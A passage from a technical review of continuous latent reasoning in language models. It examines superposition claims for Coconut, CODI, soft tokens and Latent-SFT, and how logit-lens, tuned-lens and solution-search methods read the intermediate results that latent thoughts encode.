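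Deleting a two-layer network's thoughts lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% in one training run, and from 96.0% to 30.9% on average over three. Both of the lower figures are below the 50% expected from guessing between the two candidates, so the drop can't be only a loss of information about which candidate is right. If the score came from comparing the two candidates, 13.8% would mean that the network ranked the wrong one higher 86% of the time, which would require information that distinguishes the two.

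More likely, the network often outputs a token that is neither candidate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe scoring their fine-tuned models by comparing the two candidates, but they don't say how they scored these small ones. Their other results suggest that the small networks could output any token in the vocabulary. A two-layer network with a width of only 8 scored 40.8% with its thoughts in place, and an eight-layer one scored 24.6%. Even a network that had learned nothing should get about half right if only the two candidates were compared.

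Deleting the thoughts could easily break the answer format. In Zhu and colleagues' version of this training, the answer marker always comes after several thoughts, never directly after the question. In networks that use the thought positions to pass on the two candidate nodes, deletion also removes the signal that the answer should be one of them.

The deletion result shows that these networks, unlike fine-tuned GPT-2, depend on something at the thought positions. But it doesn't measure how much of the answer the thoughts supply. Zhu and colleagues' two-layer network solved about 75% of the problems when they trained it to answer without any steps, so much of the answer is available from the question. Scoring only the two candidates would separate the two effects. A more direct test of superposition would replace one node's embedding inside a thought with another's, which predictably changes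 the hand-built network's answer.

### Width, depth and training

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that success depends on the network's width and not its depth. Their main evidence comes from networks with about 15 million parameters each, in which they added layers and reduced the width to compensate. They also trained networks of the same depths at the full width of 768. The accuracies of both sets with thoughts, in percent over three runs, are as follows.

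| Layers | Width in the equal-parameter set | Accuracy at that width | Accuracy at width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 96.9 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 71.7 |

Accuracy falls almost the same way when the width stays at 768. The narrow network does as well as the wide one at twelve layers. The decline in the equal-parameter set therefore comes mostly from the added depth.

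Deep networks may simply be harder to train. In their follow-up, Zhu and colleagues found that a twelve-layer network scored 67.4% with the training settings that worked for a two-layer network. It scored 99.6% when they halved the learning rate and extended the first stage to 400 epochs.

Depth also seems to affect how much a network relies on its thoughts. At width 768, deleting the thoughts lowers accuracy by an average of 65 percentage points in two-layer networks, 15 in eight-layer networks and 17 in twelve-layer networks, though the twelve-layer runs vary widely. On three-step puzzles, the final answer appears early in the eight- and twelve-layer networks, with no progression through the intermediate nodes, much as in fine-tuned GPT-2. These results suggest that greater depth sometimes induces shortcuts, perhaps because a deeper network can do more of the computation in a single pass,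 although Rizvi-Martel and colleagues state in their main text that it does not.

There is better evidence for the importance of width in networks of fixed depth. These are the results for two layers.

| Width | With thoughts (%) | Without thoughts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.9 | 62.3 |
| 128 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 75.4 | 27.2 |
| 384 | 91.6 | 57.8 |
| 768 | 96.7 | 32.0 |

Networks with a width of 128 or less barely use their thoughts. Extra layers don't make up for missing width, since a network of width 64 reaches only 68.3% even with twelve layers. The graphs have about 28 nodes, so the theoretical lower bound on width is of that order, and the construction's three blocks for 40 tokens would take up 120 coordinates. Trained networks must be considerably wider than either figure before the thoughts become useful.

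How much more is uncertain, because these networks are sensitive to their training settings. In the follow-up, a two-layer network with a width of 384 scored only 62.0%, almost 30 points below Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' result for the same width and depth. At width 768, halving the learning rate lowered accuracy to 62.1%, and a first stage of 300 epochs brought it back to 97.0%. Longer training might also raise accuracy in some of the narrow networks.

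## What pretrained models do when given several candidates at once

Small networks trained only on graphs learn to represent several nodes in one vector. A pretrained language model was trained on input vectors that each represent a single word, so it may not be able to process two words in one vector. A direct test is to give it a vector that mixes several words and track each word through the layers. If all but one disappear, the model can't use the others in a search.

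The mixtures in these tests are soft tokens, in which each word $x$ is weighted by the probability $p(x)$ that the model gives it as the next word:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_x p(x)\, e(x).$$

An experimenter knows which words are mixed in a soft token, unlike in a Coconut thought, and can therefore also run the model on each word separately. Let $P_a$ and $P_b$ be the model's predictions after the words $a$ and $b$. If the model follows both words in parallel, its prediction after a mixture with weights $w$ and $1-w$ should be close to $wP_a + (1-w)P_b$. Gozeten and colleagues assumed this in their analysis of parallel tracking. If the model follows only $a$, its prediction should be close to $P_a$.

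### Mixtures that are hardly mixed

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers, and Qwen2-1.5B, a small base model with 28. Both models worked through maths problems using soft tokens made from the 15 most probable words. Every 50 steps, the researchers applied vocabulary projection at five layers, from the first to the last, and measured the entropy of the resulting distribution, $H = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$. Entropy is 0 if one word has all the probability, and $\ln 2$ (about 0.69 nats) if two words share it equally.

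The entropy at each layer was almost the same as when the models reasoned in ordinary words. In QwQ-32B it was high in the early and middle layers and close to zero in the last. The two kinds of run produced different solutions, so Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also replaced one soft token at a time with its most probable word, keeping everything before it the same. The hidden states barely changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in QwQ-32B and 0.998 in Qwen2-1.5B, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way.

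But the input mixtures were already close to single words. The entropy of the mixing weights averaged 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B and 0.10 in Qwen2-1.5B. In a two-word mixture, those values correspond to weights of about 96% and 4% for QwQ-32B, and 98% and 2% for Qwen2-1.5B. Replacing such a mixture with its top word should change little, whether the network ignores the other word or processes it in proportion to its weight.

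The entropy comparison has the same weakness. Averaging several distributions can raise the entropy above the weighted average of their entropies by at most the entropy of the mixing weights. Even perfect parallel processing in QwQ-32B would therefore add no more than 0.18 nats on average, on a scale that runs to about 12 for its vocabulary. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that such inputs leave little superposition to exploit. The mixing entropy varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.34 nats in QwQ-32B, so some steps must have been much more evenly mixed, and it would be useful to examine those separately.

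### Equal weights

One way around the problem is to ignore the model's probabilities and weight every word in the mixture equally. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did this in the two Qwen models with the top 3, 10 and 15 words, and report that the hidden states in the middle layers were still close to those produced by the top word alone. Equal weights carry no information about which word was most probable, so the network would have to identify it again from the context.

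The experimenters measure closeness by the divergence between two vocabulary projections. In the middle layers, these projections are spread over many words whatever the input, so two of them can look alike even when the underlying hidden states differ. For comparison, the experimenters plot the divergence from a uniform distribution. The divergence between the projections for two unrelated words would be a better baseline, because it would show how far apart projections are when the inputs differ.

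Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested Pythia-1B, an older model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. Here they mixed $k$ words chosen at random, each with weight $1/k$. For every $k$, the entropy fell steeply in the last layers. In a copy of the network with random weights, it stayed near its maximum in every layer. Across the checkpoints, the final-layer entropy fell gradually from near the maximum. They conclude that pretraining teaches a model to commit to a single token, because next-word prediction rewards this.

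The untrained baseline shows that the architecture alone doesn't cause the drop in entropy. But the drop may have nothing to do with mixtures, because an untrained network also gives a nearly flat prediction after a single word, and any model's predictions become sharper as it learns. A flat distribution over Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens has an entropy of about 10.8 nats. If the trained model represented all ten words and assigned all its probability to one next token for each, its entropy would be at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, so it would also appear to collapse. A proper test would compare a mixture with its separate words in the same trained model. Random words are also a strange set of candidates, since no context makes them all plausible.

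Low entropy in the final layer is also weak evidence that earlier layers have settled on one candidate. The final layer predicts the next word, and two candidates represented in the middle layers may lead to the same next word. Later positions can also draw on the middle layers, so a candidate that is present only there could still influence later output. Coconut is more vulnerable to a collapse in the final layer because it passes that layer's hidden state on as the next thought.

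In fine-tuned GPT-2, the collapse in the last layer persists after Coconut training. Entropy is low in every layer at continuous thoughts, whereas at written steps it starts high and falls by layers 8 or 9. The low entropy in early layers may result from GPT-2 using the same matrix for input and output, rather than from the model making an early decision at each thought. Because the matrix is shared, a thought that favoured one word as an output still favours it when it comes back as an input. In a two-layer network trained from scratch, by contrast, thoughts have higher entropy than written steps.

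### The most probable word takes over

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, compared a model's predictions after a mixture of words with its predictions after separate words. They collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on competition maths problems. At steps with soft tokens, they ran the model on the mixture, on its most probable word and on its second most probable word. They measured the difference between the predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and reaches its maximum when two distributions have no words in common. The prediction after the mixture was usually almost identical to the one after the top word, and often nearly as different as possible from the one after the second word.

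This result alone doesn't show whether the model ignores the second word or gives it its proper share. If the two words led to completely different predictions and the model averaged those predictions perfectly, the divergences, as a percentage of the maximum, would be as follows.

| Weights in the mixture | From the top word's prediction | From the second word's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 3 | 86 |
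| 60 to 40 | 24 | 40 |

The first row already resembles what Wu and colleagues found, and most natural mixtures in this model are about that lopsided.

Their second experiment is more informative because it uses the weights in the other row, 0.6 and 0.4, which they set by hand. They selected steps where the two leading words led to clearly different predictions. At each layer, they counted how many of the top five predictions for each word alone were also in the top ten for the mixture. Both counts rose over the first two or three layers, so the network seems to begin by processing both words. After that, the overlap with the first word rose to all five predictions, while the overlap with the second word declined. A network that treated the words in proportion to their weights would be unlikely to drop one that made up 40% of the input.

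The second word's overlap never reached zero. Wu and colleagues attribute the remainder to words that both continuations share, though counting words can't rule out that a trace of the second path survives. They also found steps where the mixture led to a prediction that the top word alone would not have produced. Still, the overlap results are the best evidence that a pretrained network prunes alternatives within a single pass. The effect compounds over many steps because each prediction follows the top word and supplies the next mixture, so the resulting chain resembles one written by always choosing the most probable word.

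Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning*, took two correct written solutions to the same problem, with the same number of steps and tokens, and averaged their embeddings position by position with equal weights. A model trained to reason in words gave the right answer 99.99% of the time, compared with 100% when it read one solution unmixed. This doesn't show that it followed both solutions, because either would have led it to the same answer. But when the second solution came from a different problem, accuracy fell to 44.33%. If the model could reliably pick out the solution that fit the question, accuracy would have fallen much less. Perhaps it often had little basis for choosing between the two final numbers.

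### Training thoughts to be mixtures

These models may fail to keep track of several alternatives only because they were never trained on mixtures. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind iCoT, provide that training in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*. They agree that mixtures behave like single words without training, but claim that their method, Latent-SFT, produces thoughts that follow several solutions at once.

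The method first builds a target for every thought. An encoder, which starts as a copy of the model, reads a written solution in chunks of two or four tokens. After each chunk, it produces a hidden state that summarises the solution so far. A softmax over the vocabulary turns this state into weights, and the weighted average of the word embeddings becomes the thought. The model is trained to predict the rest of the solution from the question and these thoughts, with the earlier written steps hidden. In a second phase, the model learns to produce the same weights itself from the question, with random noise added to the targets.

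With Llama-3.2-1B and two-token chunks, this method reaches 52.4% accuracy on the GSM8k-Aug test set, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning. Accuracy falls to 41.1% if the thoughts are raw hidden states instead of mixtures. The model therefore seems to use mixtures more easily than hidden states, but that could be because mixtures resemble its ordinary inputs rather than because they hold several candidates.

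To look for alternatives, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write other valid solutions to the test problems. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses 3 and 4 of them, and she sells the rest for \$2 each. The reference solution is 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18. An alternative is 3 + 4 = 7, (16 − 7) × 2 = 18. For each solution $m$ and thought $t$, let $q_{m,t}$ be the total probability that the thought gives to the tokens of that solution that belong at that point, counting only its 100 most probable tokens. Apart from a small constant that prevents zeros, the metric gives each solution a share

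$$P_m \propto \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_{m,t}\Big)^{1/T}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_m P_m \ln P_m\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of thoughts. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of solutions: 1 if a single solution has the whole share, and 3 if three have equal shares. Deng and colleagues count anything above 1.7 as parallel reasoning. They say that this corresponds to a split of about 70 to 30, though that split gives 1.84, and 1.7 is closer to 78 to 22.

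Most problems exceeded the threshold, and the average was roughly 3 to 4. The second-ranked solution had more than 0.6 times the share of the first.

$N_{\text{eff}}$ can be high without parallel reasoning, so these numbers don't establish it. If a thought supported none of the solutions, they would all receive the same tiny score, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ would equal the number of solutions on the list. Solutions to the same problem also share many tokens. Both solutions to Janet's problem use 16, 3 and 4 and end in 18, so a thought that encodes only one of them also raises the score of the other.

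The exponent $1/T$ also makes large differences look small. Suppose that every thought gives probability 0.9 to the tokens of one solution and 0.3 to those of another, with the sum exceeding 1 because the solutions share some tokens. The shares are then 75% and 25%, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.75, which counts as parallel. Multiplying the probabilities over ten thoughts, as one would for a complete path, would put the first solution ahead by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

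Compression also causes spread, because a thought that stands for four tokens has to favour several words even if it follows only one solution. Deng and colleagues find that most thoughts cover more than one token of the reference solution. Longer chunks give every candidate more tokens to match, which could explain why $N_{\text{eff}}$ rises with the degree of compression. A useful control would apply the metric to a model whose thoughts compress a single solution by design. One could test whether the model uses the rest of each thought by replacing the thought with its leading words from one solution and checking whether the answer changes.

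Each target comes from one written solution. The encoder doesn't receive the alternatives, so any that appear in a thought must come from its own uncertainty. By contrast, Gozeten and colleagues put the alternatives into the targets for their small models.

### Several valid solutions in the training data

If a continuous thought can hold several lines of reasoning, a model should benefit from training on several solutions to each problem. Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka (2026), in *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning*, built two datasets to test this. One consists of matrix multiplications, where $(AB)C$ and $A(BC)$ give the same product through different intermediate results, so the experimenters can control the length of a problem and the number of valid solutions. The other contains 100,000 examples based on GSM8K, with two to five distinct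 solutions per question. Kim and colleagues report that neither Coconut nor CODI gained anything from the extra solutions in these tests.

This result is less surprising given that neither method trains the model to keep the solutions apart. Coconut eventually rewards only the answer, which every valid solution shares, and CODI trains the student towards a compromise between the teacher's solutions. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that these methods exploit multiple paths on their own, but it doesn't rule out training a model to do so.

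Kim and colleagues repeated the test with CODI on GPT-2, using several correct solutions per question, which they sampled from a model that reasons in words. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage for which at least one of 512 sampled answers was right. Each figure is an average over three benchmarks.

| CODI training | Arithmetic, 1 attempt | Arithmetic, 512 attempts | Advanced maths, 1 attempt | Advanced maths, 512 attempts |
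|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.0 | 52.3 | 3.8 | 28.4 |
| Several solutions | 27.4 | 52.0 | 3.5 | 37.0 |

The extra solutions did not improve results on arithmetic, consistent with the earlier experiments. On advanced maths, they raised the 512-attempt figure by 8.6 points, but single-attempt accuracy fell slightly.

CODI always produces the same thoughts for a given question, so all 512 answers come from one set. After training on several solutions, that set evidently allows a wider range of answers. Valid solutions all end at the same number, so tracking more of them in parallel should make the model more certain of that number rather than less. The thoughts may instead hold several incompatible lines of reasoning, one of which is sometimes right, or the model may be less sure and spread its guesses more widely.

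## Reading a thought through the output vocabulary

Accuracy figures can't show which numbers or words a thought contains. The simplest way to find out is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens. It lists the words the model would favour if it had to write one at that position.

### From a vector to a list of words

Let $h^{\ell}$ be the hidden state that leaves layer $\ell$ at some position. Its projection is

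$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{\ell})\big),$$

where LN is the model's final normalisation. In GPT-2, this subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. The output matrix $W$ expects vectors that have gone through this step.

The method makes sense for inner layers because each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe the projection as the model's ordinary output with all later additions set to zero. The projection leaves out more of these additions at earlier layers.

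Projecting a Coconut thought onto the output vocabulary skips no layers or normalisation, because the thought is a final-layer state that has already been normalised. The projection is simply $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_t)$. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so a word's score also measures how strongly the thought points along that word's input embedding.

Still, Coconut's loss never rewards a thought for favouring the right word. If a thought decodes to sensible words, either the tendency is left over from training on written steps, or such vectors happen to be useful for the model's later predictions.

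Interpreting CODI's projections requires more caution, because researchers read the final-layer state $h_t$, but the model receives $g(h_t)$, the output of a small extra network. The network $g$ can't add information, but it can discard some of what $h_t$ contains or amplify a part that hardly affects the word scores. A number that stands out in the projection may therefore be faint in the next input, or the reverse. Shen and colleagues suggest that the network helps the model distinguish thoughts from words, which would mean that it changes the vectors systematically.

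### What a short list of words leaves out

Suppose a model has three dimensions and three words, whose rows in the output matrix are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$. The thought $(2,1,5)$, already normalised, gives the words scores of 2, 1 and −2, which a softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The thought's largest component, the 5, has no effect because every row has a zero in that position. The thoughts $(2,1,0)$ and $(2,1,-40)$ would have the same projection, although the next pass through the network could process all three very differently.

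A real model differs from this example in an important way, because it has far more words than dimensions (about 50,000 against 768 in GPT-2). For any two words $i$ and $j$, with rows $w_i$ and $w_j$,

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h_t.$$

Each pair of words gives one equation for the 768 unknown coordinates of $h_t$. The full list of probabilities determines the thought if the differences between word vectors span all 768 dimensions. In practice, the list nearly determines the thought, but rounding errors make $h_t$ imprecise along directions in which the word vectors barely differ.

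If the example had a fourth word with row $(0,1,-1)$, that word's score would be −4 and its probability about 0.002. The second word would still have a probability of about 0.26. The logarithm of the ratio of the second word's probability to the fourth's would be 5, which is the missing component. Someone who looked only at the top two words would not find it.

Most of the information loss comes from keeping only the top few words. The top ten probabilities give ten equations for the vector's 768 unknown components, and the other words add only the condition that they all score lower. Two thoughts can share the same top ten words and still lead the model to different answers, and a number missing from the top ten may well still be encoded in the vector.

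Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the projection is also limited to things that have their own token. A list of single tokens can show at best a piece of a name like "brimpus". Small whole numbers usually have their own tokens, which is one reason the clearest readings come from arithmetic.

### The first readings

Hao and colleagues included one decoded example in the first version of their paper, from December 2024. The word problem reduces to 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, and the model used one thought per written step. The first thought decoded to tokens such as "180", " 180" (a separate token because of the leading space) and "9". Both numbers are plausible first results, because the calculation can start with 3 × 60 = 180 or 3 × 3 = 9. Hao and colleagues took this as a sign that the thought encodes a distribution over different solutions. But this is only one problem, and uncertainty about the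 first product could produce the same tokens.

Longer examples show how the readings develop. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded Carmen's problem with Coconut and GPT-2. Shen and colleagues decoded a problem in which Walt walks 4 miles on Monday, six times as far on Tuesday and 41 miles in total from Monday to Wednesday. The reference solution for Wednesday's distance is 4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28, 41 − 28 = 13. The table gives some of the words near the top of each list, starting with the most probable.

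| Vector | Coconut, Carmen's problem | CODI, Walt's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Thought 1 | answer marker, 3, 10 | 24, 16, 26 |
| Thought 2 | 30, 20 | punctuation |
| Thought 3 | end-of-text marker, "whereas" | 28, "self", 32 |
| Thought 4 | answer marker, 5, 8 | punctuation |
| Thought 5 | 40, 44 | 28, "self", 32 |
| Thought 6 | answer marker, 30 | closing bracket, punctuation |
| Final state, not fed back | 70, 74 | 28, "self", 32 |

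There are seven readings for six thoughts because the model also produces a final-layer state when it processes the sixth thought. The closing marker comes next, so the model never takes this seventh vector as input.

In Carmen's problem, the numbers follow the reference solution closely. The 3 and the 10 come just before their product, 30, and the 5 and the 8 come just before 40. The answer, 70, ranks first only in the vector that the model doesn't feed back. A reader who knew nothing about the model could reconstruct almost all of the solution, but not the operators.

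In Walt's problem, 24 is the top word in the first thought. The model produces that vector before it has received any thought, so it must have worked out 4 × 6 while processing the question. 28 appears in the third thought and twice more after that. The model correctly answers 13, but 13 is not among the top five words at any latent step. This may be because the teacher's text in CODI's training leaves out the last equation, so the model learns to do the final subtraction after the thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CODI example has the same pattern. The solution is 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15, 5 × 15 = 75, but the final reading is 15.

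Every second CODI reading in Walt's problem is punctuation. Shen and colleagues guess that these thoughts are placeholders or transitional states, perhaps because the model needs more than one pass per calculation. The projection can't show whether this is right, because a vector that scores highest for an exclamation mark may still encode a number that projecting with $W$ doesn't reveal.

### How often the numbers match

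Shen and colleagues then checked whether such examples were typical. They took the problems that CODI answered correctly, decoded the thoughts into their top five words and compared these words with the intermediate results in the reference solution. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. If a problem counts as a match only when all its intermediate results appear, each result is found about 97%, 92% and 91% of the time, respectively, so the decline may come mostly from having more results to find.

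The rates are high, but the design leaves out two comparisons. It covers only correct answers, so it can't show whether the same numbers also appear when the model answers incorrectly. It also has no baseline for chance matches. Taking five words from each of six or seven vectors gives about thirty words, and for Walt's problem these include 16, 21, 26, 30 and 32 as well as 24 and 28. Some matches would occur even if the model only favoured numbers of about the right size. Dilgren and Wiegreffe later added both comparisons in a larger study of complete solutions.

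Shen and colleagues also listed the positions that each latent step attends to most, and report that the operands of a calculation often appear among them. For Walt's problem, the lists include the right operands but don't distinguish them from the other numbers. The list for the step that produces 24 contains all three numbers in the question, 4, 6 and 41. The list for the step that produces 28 contains the same three and the position that produced 24.

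They also tested whether CODI's thoughts do more than pass on the decoded words. They turned CODI's typical readings into written solutions, such as "20, 7, 27" followed by the result, and trained GPT-2 to reason with those. If the thoughts only passed on these numbers, the new model should have done about as well as CODI.

| GPT-2 trained to use | Accuracy on GSM8k (%) |
|---|---|
| No intermediate steps | 19.1 |
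| Intermediate results in writing | 34.0 |
| Intermediate results and operators in writing | 35.7 |
| CODI's continuous thoughts | 43.7 |
| Full written equations | 44.1 |

The written numbers account for more than half of CODI's advantage over answering directly, but leave eight to ten points unexplained. Shen and colleagues conclude that CODI learns something richer than a list of intermediate results. The thoughts may well carry more than their top words, as the count of equations suggests they could. But a difference in training could also explain part of the gap, since CODI learns to write full equations in its role as teacher and the models trained on decoded numbers are trained without them.

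### How concentrated the readings are

A list of the ten most probable words is a better summary when those words hold most of the probability. Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured this on GSM8k-Aug for four models. In three of them (Coconut with GPT-2, Coconut with Llama-3.2-1B and CODI with GPT-2), the top ten words hold at least 90% of the probability for the median problem. For CODI with Llama, it takes about 5,000 words to reach the same share. They used ten words for all four models to keep the results comparable, so the list for CODI with Llama omits much more of the probability.

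They don't explain why this model is different. CODI's extra network may contribute, because it means $h_t$ doesn't have to resemble an input the model can use directly. But CODI with GPT-2 has the same kind of network and is as concentrated as the Coconut models, so the network can't be the whole explanation.

Ten words can also hold most of the probability without capturing the contents of the vector. The softmax magnifies differences between scores, so a word that scores 5 points below another gets less than a hundredth of its probability. In the example with four words, the top two hold 98% of the probability but reveal nothing about the thought's largest component. The 90% figure is better evidence of what the model would write if it had to write a word at that point.

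### The tuned lens

All these readings come from the final layer. Plain projection is less reliable in earlier layers, because $W$ is applied to vectors from layers that may represent the same things differently. Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well for GPT-2 but fails for several other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 for a sample text. It also systematically favoured some words. Averaged over many texts, its word frequencies in most layers of that model differed from the final output's by four to five bits, whereas the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

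Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer before the projection:

$$q_{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(A_{\ell}h^{\ell} + b_{\ell})\big).$$

The matrix $A_{\ell}$ translates from the layer's own coordinates to those that $W$ expects, and the vector $b_{\ell}$ stands in for what the later layers add on average. The language model itself stays fixed. Training starts with a translator that changes nothing and adjusts it to minimise the average of

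$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{\ell}) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q_{\ell}(x)},$$

where $p$ is the model's own final prediction at the same position. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 260,000 tokens each, or 65 million tokens in all.

Unlike an ordinary probe, which may learn to work out the correct answers itself, the tuned lens is trained only to predict what the model will output. Belrose and colleagues also found that the directions that most influence the lens tend to strongly influence the model. The method is still used on models that reason in words. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) apply it to questions such as "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" to check whether the model represents Justin Bieber internally when it names him in its written reasoning.

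The tuned lens does not change how a continuous thought is read, because a thought is a final-layer state and needs no correction. In latent reasoning, the lens is useful for earlier layers, where the model is still computing its next thought.

### Tuned lenses on CODI

In informal experiments from 2026, one experimenter tried this on a small model, a public version of CODI based on Llama-3.2-1B. The experimenter trained one lens on ordinary text positions, using 500 GSM8K problems, and others on the latent steps. The results are suggestive at most, and some conflict.

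The main example is a problem in which a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each current member recruits 2 more. Plain projection shows 8 and 16 during the latent steps. The text-trained lens also shows 10, at steps 1, 3 and 5. (The step numbers seem to count the opening marker as step 0, so step 1 produces the second thought.) The correct answer is 24, because the 8 members recruit 16 more, but the experimenter describes 10 as the final answer, which plain projection had missed. If the model answered 10, the lens revealed the error before the model gave its answer. Otherwise, the 10 may be a by-product of the lens or an abandoned calculation, such as 8 + 2.

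Over a larger set of problems, the same lens found final answers most often at steps 2 and 4, rather than at the odd steps in the example. This held whether the experimenter counted only the top word or up to the top ten. However, the write-up calls the counted number the final answer in some places and the intermediate answer in others, so it isn't clear which one peaks at those steps.

The word "Therefore" appears among the top words only after step 3, and becomes more frequent up to step 6. The experimenter suggests that the model reaches an answer at step 3 and marks its conclusion at step 5. A simpler possibility is that the model tracks how many thoughts are left, since it always produces six and "Therefore" tends to come near the end of written solutions. A lens trained only on step 5 also produced the word at steps 1 and 3, so the choice of training data for the lens can make the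 word appear at those steps.

The lenses trained on latent steps did worse, although they were expected to do better. They mostly reproduced the final layer's reading and failed on ordinary text. The experimenter blames overfitting, which is plausible because each layer's translator has about 4.2 million adjustable numbers, and 500 problems with six latent steps each would provide only 3,000 vectors. But the lenses are also trained to reproduce the final layer's reading. At a latent step, the target $p$ is the projection of the next thought, a word distribution that the model never uses to write anything. A lens trained on the odd steps showed almost only numbers, while one trained on the even steps showed mostly words and line breaks. Each lens had evidently learned what the final layer tends to favour at the steps it was trained on, and it showed the same kinds of output wherever the experimenter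 used it.

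## Recovering and checking whole solutions from decoded words

In a complete solution, each intermediate result has to follow from earlier numbers. In Carmen's problem, 30 has to come from 10 and 3, and 70 from 30 and 40. Shen and colleagues' match rates only count how many of the results appear. Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote two algorithms that look for complete chains of calculations in the decoded words. The first searches for a solution that the experimenter already knows. The second generates candidate solutions and tests them by changing numbers in the question. They applied both algorithms to Coconut and CODI, each with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, on GSM8k-Aug, the only one of their three datasets on which the models needed the continuous thoughts.

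### Searching backwards for a known solution

The first algorithm takes the ten most probable words at each thought and works backward through the reference solution. The final answer must be among the top ten words at the position where the model gives its answer. The operands of the last step must appear among the top ten at earlier positions, the operands used to compute those must appear earlier still, and so on until every number in the solution is matched to a position.

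In Carmen's problem, the GPT-2 Coconut model answers 70, so the search needs a 30 and a 40. The 40 is the top word of the fifth thought, and its operands, 5 and 8, are both in the fourth. The 30 appears in the first, second and sixth thoughts. Its operands, 10 and 3, must come from earlier thoughts, which rules out the first. Both are in the first thought, so the second and sixth would work. The algorithm gives priority to high ranks and early positions, so it chooses the second, where 30 is the top word. The search succeeds because all seven numbers now have a place.

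It succeeded in this strict form on 54% of the problems that the model answered correctly.

### What each allowance concedes

The success rate rises to 65% if the search also accepts other correct solutions from the MultiChain GSM8k-Aug dataset. Accepting them is reasonable because a model's reasoning is no harder to read when it takes a different valid route. But the claim is then that the thoughts contain any one of the known solutions rather than a particular one, and having more solutions makes a chance match a little more likely.

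The rate rises to 93% under a much looser test that also lets operands come from the question. All four of Carmen's starting numbers are in the question, so only 30 and 40 have to be decoded from the thoughts, in either order. A two-step solution usually requires just one decoded number, and a one-step solution requires none, so every correct answer to a one-step problem counts as a success. The 93% is therefore evidence about intermediate results, much like Shen and colleagues' match rates, and no longer shows that the thoughts contain whole calculations. Allowing operands from the question still makes sense, because the model can attend to the question at every step and doesn't need to copy its numbers into the thoughts.

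For the other three models, the search finds a solution for 65% to 71% of correct answers with this allowance, but for only 8% to 17% without it. Their thoughts show results but seldom operands. The GPT-2 Coconut model may show more because it learned to replace each written step with two thoughts. In Carmen's problem, one thought of each pair shows the operands and the next shows the result.

For a number that spans several tokens, the search only needs to find the first non-zero integer token, so a 5 can stand for 0.5. It ignores operators because the decoded words hardly ever include them.

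Another of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples shows why the missing operators matter. Bailey receives \$5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with \$100. How much did she start with? The reference solution is 5 × 8 = 40, then 100 − 40 = 60, but the GPT-2 Coconut model answers 140. Its thoughts contain 5, 8, 40 and 100, and 60 ranks sixth at the answer position, so the search counts the reference solution as found. The model seems to have added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it, which the search can't detect without the operators.

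The search finds longer solutions less often. With question numbers allowed, its success rate falls from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones for the GPT-2 Coconut model, and from 85% to 20% for CODI with GPT-2. The decline is only partly due to longer solutions having more numbers to find. If each intermediate result appeared in Coconut's thoughts 99% of the time, independently of the others, the search would find all four results of a five-step solution 96% of the time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the decline to the models' limited capacity for long solutions. This is consistent with six thoughts, at two per step, covering only three steps.

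### Wrong answers and random solutions

A search through ten words at every position might find a solution by chance, so as a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five solutions taken at random from other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five in only 2% to 8% of cases, even when operands could come from the question.

This rules out the worst case, in which the lists contain so many numbers that any solution fits. But the baseline is easy to beat, because a random solution has its own final answer, which the algorithm must find among the top ten words at the answer position, and most of its operands don't appear in the question. A harder test would use wrong solutions built from the right question. For the Carmen question, one could pair the numbers incorrectly, as in 3 × 5 = 15 and 10 × 8 = 80, and check how often 15 and 80 appear in the thoughts.

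When the models answered incorrectly, the search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe observe that in these cases the thoughts encode an incorrect solution more strongly than the correct one, as in Bailey's problem.

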